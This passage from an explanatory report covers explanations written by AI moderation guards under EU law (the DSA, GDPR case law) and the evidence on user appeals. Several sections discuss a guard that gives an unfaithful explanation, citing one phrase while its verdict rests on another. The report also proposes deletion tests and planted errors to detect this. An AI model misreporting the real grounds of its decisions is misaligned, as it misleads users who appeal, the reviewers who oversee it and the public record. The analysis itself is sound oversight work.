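A guard's owner could also use planted errors to test whether the guard's explanations help the owner's own moderators catch wrong verdicts, a question the published experiments don't answer for a particular guard and its moderators. The owner would randomly choose half of the planted errors to show with the guard's explanation, show the rest with only the verdict, and compare the shares that the moderators catch. About 100 planted errors in each half would usually be enough to detect a fall in the share caught from 60% to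 40%, but detecting a fall from 60% to 50% would take nearly 400 in each half.

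## What can an explanation do for a user who appeals?

A user deciding whether to appeal and what to argue may have only the platform's notice to work from, whereas a moderator who doubts an explanation can compare it with the post and the policy.

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out a platform's duties to a user who appeals and to the people who later review its decision. Some of these duties apply only to larger companies.

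| Stage | Article | Who has the duty | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of the removal | 17 | Every service that stores users' content | The member needs the rule, the words that broke it and the way to appeal |
| Internal complaint | 20 | Online platforms, except small firms | The reviewer needs the post, the rule and the member's argument |
| Outside dispute body | 21 | Online platforms, except small firms | The body needs the post and the full policy, with its exceptions |
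| Public database | 24 | Online platforms, except small firms | Researchers need the ground for the decision and the part that automation played |
| Yearly audit | 37 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | The auditor needs the records and access to the guard |

If a small firm runs the neighbourhood forum, it must give its members a statement of reasons but doesn't have to offer them an appeal. Members could still go to court, but few would do so over a post about a dog. If the forum belongs to a very large platform instead, all five duties apply.

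### What the notice has to contain

Article 17 applies when a platform removes, hides or demotes content, stops payments to a user or suspends an account, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The platform must give its reasons by the date the restriction starts, if it has the user's electronic contact details. Bulk commercial spam is exempt.

The statement has to cover the restriction itself, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, an explanation of why the content breaks it, and the ways to challenge the decision. For the dog post, an adequate notice might read:

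> We removed your post of 3 June under our rule on threats. You wrote that after one more night of howling you would put "something in its bowl". We took this as a plan to harm your neighbour's dog. An automated system found the post and removed it without human review. You can complain to us free of charge until 3 December, or go to a certified dispute body or a court.

A reasoning guard could write the second and third sentences, and ordinary software could fill in the rest. A guard that returns only a category could supply the rule but not explain why this post breaks it, so the platform would have to send everyone the same paragraph about threats.

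The specific explanation shows the member which inference to dispute. They can reply that they meant a chew to keep the dog quiet, or that the whole group knows how they talk. If the explanation said only "Your post breaks our rule on threats", they would have to guess which sentence led to the decision, and might use their appeal to apologise for the "damn".

The duty to disclose automation addresses a concern that predates it. In 2021 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews moderation decisions by Meta (then called Facebook), reviewed the removal of a breast cancer awareness post from Instagram. The company's software had removed the post by mistake, and the Board recommended that the company tell users when it enforces its rules automatically.

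Research on Reddit suggests that users learn from reasons. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* and found that explaining a removal lowered the odds that the user would have another post removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, and communities that explain removals may also have clearer rules, which could account for some of the effect. Reddit's bots mostly apply simple rules written by moderators, such as a ban on certain words in titles, so the reason they give is usually the real one. The benefit may not carry over to a moderation model whose explanations are unfaithful.

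In *"Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?"* (2019), Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users whose posts had recently been removed. 37% did not understand why, and those who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair. This is a good result when the removal was right, but a fluent explanation could also make a wrong removal feel fair and discourage an appeal that would have succeeded. The survey did not test explanations written by a language model.

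### What platforms report to the public database

Article 24 requires platforms to send their decisions and statements of reasons, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission runs. Each entry is a form with fixed fields, including whether automated means detected the content and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2023, *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*). Platforms fill in the forms themselves, so Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) call the data self-reported in *The DSA Transparency Database*.

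Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Transparency*, point out that the database covers individual decisions, whereas earlier transparency reports gave only totals over six months or more. This was a large improvement, but the entries contain little detail. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, summarise earlier studies, which found that platforms rarely use the optional fields for adding detail, that the free-text explanations are often formulaic and machine-generated, and that nearly half of the platforms in one analysis gave no meaningful information beyond the required category.

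They also cite an estimate by Kaushal and colleagues that more than 99.8% of statements rest on the platform's own terms and not on a law. Article 17 allows either ground, and a platform's rules often go further than the law, so this isn't necessarily a failing. But it makes the explanation more important, because a user can look up a criminal statute and find court decisions that interpret it, while a platform's rule on "harmful behaviour" may have no public interpretation.

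Vague entries are partly due to the form itself, which has 17 categories and requires the platform to choose one. The dog post could correctly go under "animal welfare", "violence" or the catch-all for other violations of the platform's terms. Ranucci and colleagues found the same overlap in the published list, where the catch-all has its own entries for nudity and age restrictions, although age restrictions also appear under the protection of minors.

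The researchers then had GPT-4.1 sort 447 policy documents from 31 services into the categories. The catch-all received 21.4% of the assignments, more than any other category, although the model had no legal risk to avoid. This evidence is weak because the model's labels agreed poorly with those of the one person who checked a sample (precision 0.30, recall 0.43). The overlap in the published list is a better argument because it doesn't depend on the model.

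A reasoning guard could easily fill in the optional fields. For the dog post, it might add that the threat was conditional and aimed at an animal. But the database doesn't include the post, so outside readers couldn't check the entry against the content or run the guard again. An unfaithful explanation would enter the public record unchecked and could mislead researchers, who can at least recognize a vague entry as uninformative.

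Some researchers outside the platforms have tried to fill the gap. Ranucci and colleagues report that *LLMs to the Rescue* (Aspromonte and colleagues, 2024) used language models to explain platforms' statements by retrieving the relevant sections of their terms. This could help a user find the rule, but the models had no part in the original decision, so their explanations could match the real reasons only by coincidence. Better retrieval also can't make a vague rule clearer. Eßer and Spanakis (2025) linked TikTok's statements to the most relevant clause in its terms, annotated 100 of them, and concluded that both the statements and the clauses were often too broad to be informative.

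### A reviewer who reads the explanation first

Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds, and must reply with reasons. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, which the platform may not make "solely on the basis of automated means". So although the guard can remove the dog post on its own, qualified staff must be involved in rejecting the appeal.

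The Article doesn't specify how much the human reviewer has to do. A reviewer who reads the guard's explanation, finds it sensible and clicks "uphold" has taken part in the decision, but hasn't really given the member a second opinion. The experiments on overreliance give good reason to expect reviewers to do this. In appeals, the guard's explanation also makes it easier to uphold a removal, because the reviewer can paste it into the reply. To reverse the removal, they have to write their own reasons, with dozens of other cases waiting.

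The reviewer can't avoid the explanation entirely, because the member's complaint answers the notice and will often repeat it ("You claim I was going to poison the dog"). But the platform can control the order in which things appear:

1. The reviewer reads the post, the surrounding conversation and the full rules, and records a provisional verdict with the rule and the words that support it.
2. The reviewer reads the complaint and changes the verdict if the complaint adds a fact or a good argument.
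3. The reviewer opens the guard's explanation.

If the queue also includes complaints about posts that stayed up, the reviewer doesn't know the guard's verdict at the first step.

An appeal differs most from ordinary review in the second step. The member may say they had bought a chew for the dog and attach the receipt, or another neighbour may confirm that the two owners joke about it. The guard had none of this information, so even a faithful explanation of its decision cannot address it.

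By the third step, the explanation can help the reviewer without steering the decision. It may point to something the reviewer missed, such as the exception for exaggeration or a word with a local meaning. If the reviewer thinks the guard was wrong, the explanation suggests which reading to report to the policy's owner, although only rerunning the guard on edited copies would confirm that it relied on that reading.

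It also shows whether the reviewer and the notice agree on the ground. Suppose the notice called the post a threat, but the reviewer decides it is harassment of the neighbour instead. The post would stay down, and the member would have used the appeal to answer the wrong accusation. A fair reply would give the new ground and let them respond to it. Article 20 requires a reasoned reply but doesn't expressly provide for a second round, so the member might have to take the new argument to an outside body.

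Rerunning the same guard would not replace a reviewer. Na found that verdicts mostly stay the same on a rerun, so a guard that misclassified a post will most likely do so again and write a new explanation for the same mistake.

### What the outside body can see

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to any certified body, with or without filing a complaint first. The service must be free or nearly free for the user, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. Both sides must engage in good faith, but the body can't impose a binding settlement. It normally has 90 days to decide.

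Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) contains the largest published set of results with enough detail to interpret. The centre is a certified body that handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content, and its experts decide whether the platform followed its own policies.

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the centre made about 10,300 decisions, but it saw the content in only about 2,900 of them. In the rest, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default without judging whether the platform was right.

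The centre reviewed 591 cases of removed posts and overturned 306 (52%). Under the platforms' rules on violence and crime, which would probably cover the dog post, it overturned 12 of 20. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%.

The 52% is not the error rate of the platforms' removals, because users choose which removals to dispute and presumably dispute the more doubtful ones. The platforms also affected the sample, since about 1,200 further decisions on removed posts were defaults. If the centre had decided those cases on the merits too, its overall overturn rate could have been anywhere from about 17% to about 84%. The figures also don't separate automated removals from those by human moderators.

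The centre's results also measure only wrong verdicts, not wrong reasons. If its experts agreed that the dog post was a threat, they would uphold the removal whether the guard had flagged it because of the bowl or the "damn". A decision in the user's favour would leave the guard unchanged unless the platform looked into the cause.

A specific reason could make a removal easier to dispute. In December 2025, for example, a Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude from Facebook. The nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require, so the centre recommended restoring the photo for adults, and Meta did so in March 2026. If a guard's notice had named visible nipples as the violation, the photographer could have answered in one sentence and a reviewer could have checked the answer quickly. A notice that cited only "adult nudity" would have been harder to answer, because the photo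 did show a naked person.

The centre usually couldn't decide disputes about suspended accounts because it rarely got enough of the underlying content. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes and asked each time for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but it got enough to decide fewer than 150 on the merits. Platforms sometimes replied that they couldn't find the post, or sent the text of the user's profile instead.

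If the platform has lost the post, it could send the centre the guard's stored explanation, but the centre would then be reviewing the guard's account of the evidence instead of the evidence itself. The explanation might misquote the post or leave out a "just kidding" on the next line, and the experts would have no way to notice.

### The EU court's ruling on automated decisions

Like the DSA, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the EU interpreted the GDPR in a dispute that closely resembles the problem of an unfaithful explanation.

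A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the agency had reached this result, it gave her an explanation that was easy to understand but contradicted the decision. The information it provided showed very good credit standing, and the agency said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

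The Austrian court that referred the case asked whether the customer was entitled to check such information, arguing that otherwise every company could give incorrect information and the right would be meaningless. The Court of Justice of the EU held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that people who don't understand what led to a decision can't effectively contest it. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, a legal commentary, the agency must therefore account for the assessment it actually carried out, including the discrepancy.

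The Court did not demand technical detail such as a formula or a list of every step, which would not be intelligible enough. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is similar to the edits that test a guard's evidence phrases. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a German commentary from Datenschutz notizen, adds that the explanation has to relate to the individual case, not just to general principles.

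Among moderation decisions, the ruling covers only those that a company bases solely on automated processing of personal data and that have legal effects or affect the person similarly seriously. Removing one post about a dog probably doesn't qualify, but suspending an account through which someone earns a living might. Appeals Centre Europe reports that suspensions can cut people off from a crucial source of income.

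A decision may fall outside the rule if a human moderator is involved, though perhaps not always. In an earlier case, from 2023, about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court treated the agency's score as an automated decision in its own right where another company relied heavily on it. A platform whose moderators confirm nearly everything the guard flags could face a similar argument, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept it.

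### Would a plausible but unfaithful explanation be enough?

In the earlier scenario, the guard reacts to "damn" but its notice cites the bowl. The notice is clear and specific, it applies a real rule, and the member can contest it. The DSA can be read two ways on whether that is sufficient.

On one reading of Article 17, the platform must disclose the grounds on which it based the decision, because the article refers to the "facts and circumstances relied on in taking the decision" and to the contractual ground "relied on". The bowl played no part in the verdict, so the notice is false, even if the bowl were an excellent reason to remove the post. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* supports this reading by analogy, because the Court linked the right to contest a decision to knowledge of what the company had actually applied. The analogy is limited because the judgment interprets a different law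 with different wording.

On the other reading, the platform must give reasons that it is prepared to defend and that the user can challenge. Article 17 also requires the platform to explain why the content "is considered" to break the terms, and to give information that lets the user make effective use of the available remedies. Lawyers who favour this reading could point out that nobody examines the private motives of a human moderator, who may also have reacted to the swearing. Similarly, a judge's written opinion is assessed on its arguments, whatever first inclined the judge to one side. The dispute body will compare the post with the policy in any case.

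The disagreement depends largely on who made the decision. If a moderator reads the post, finds the guard's argument about the bowl convincing and confirms the removal for that reason, the platform did rely on the bowl. The notice is then accurate about the platform's decision, though wrong about the guard's. If the guard removed the post without human review, nobody at the platform considered the bowl, and it's hard to see how the platform relied on it. The first reading therefore seems stronger for fully automated removals, and the second is more defensible when a person has really judged the case.

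An explanation that only helps users contest a removal protects only those who appeal. In the case behind the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* decision (2022), Meta had mistakenly added a cartoon to a bank of banned images, and its software removed every post that matched. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, yet the image stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Users could have contested a notice that argued that the cartoon broke a rule, but each successful appeal would have restored only one post. A notice that disclosed the match to a banned image would have pointed users and reviewers to the mistake in the bank.

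Even if courts adopted the second reading, a guard that reacts to swear words could cause the platform trouble under Article 14, which requires platforms to apply their terms in a diligent, objective and proportionate way. Enforcing the threats rule against people for swearing is arguably neither diligent nor objective.

A platform could reduce the risk without waiting for a court. Before it sends a notice, its software could delete the phrase that the guard cites and run the guard again. If the verdict is still "unsafe", the platform could send the case to a moderator. This would sometimes delay a good explanation, because another part of the post may be enough for the verdict on its own. But the check adds only one run for each removal, which is 2.3% more runs in the forum's month of 10,000 posts and 230 flags. Since Article 17 requires reasons to be as precise as "reasonably possible",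 a platform would struggle to argue that the check was too burdensome.

### Who could test the explanations

Neither the member nor the dispute body can run the guard on edited posts, but the auditors of very large platforms could under Article 37 of the DSA. At least once a year, at the platform's expense, they must check whether it has met its duties under the DSA, including those on notices and complaints. The platform must answer their questions and give them all relevant data, and a recital mentions data about algorithmic systems. If their opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to report how it will act on their recommendations or to justify not doing so.

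None of this expressly requires a test of faithfulness. Article 15 makes platforms publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated tools, but it doesn't mention the accuracy of the reasons. A platform could report that its guard makes the right decision 95% of the time even if a third of its notices cite the wrong ground. Whether auditors look for such errors will depend largely on how they read Article 17.

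Auditors could run the deletion test on a few hundred notices, with random words as a control. If the platform had not kept the records they needed, Article 37 would require them to state in their report which elements they could not audit, and why.
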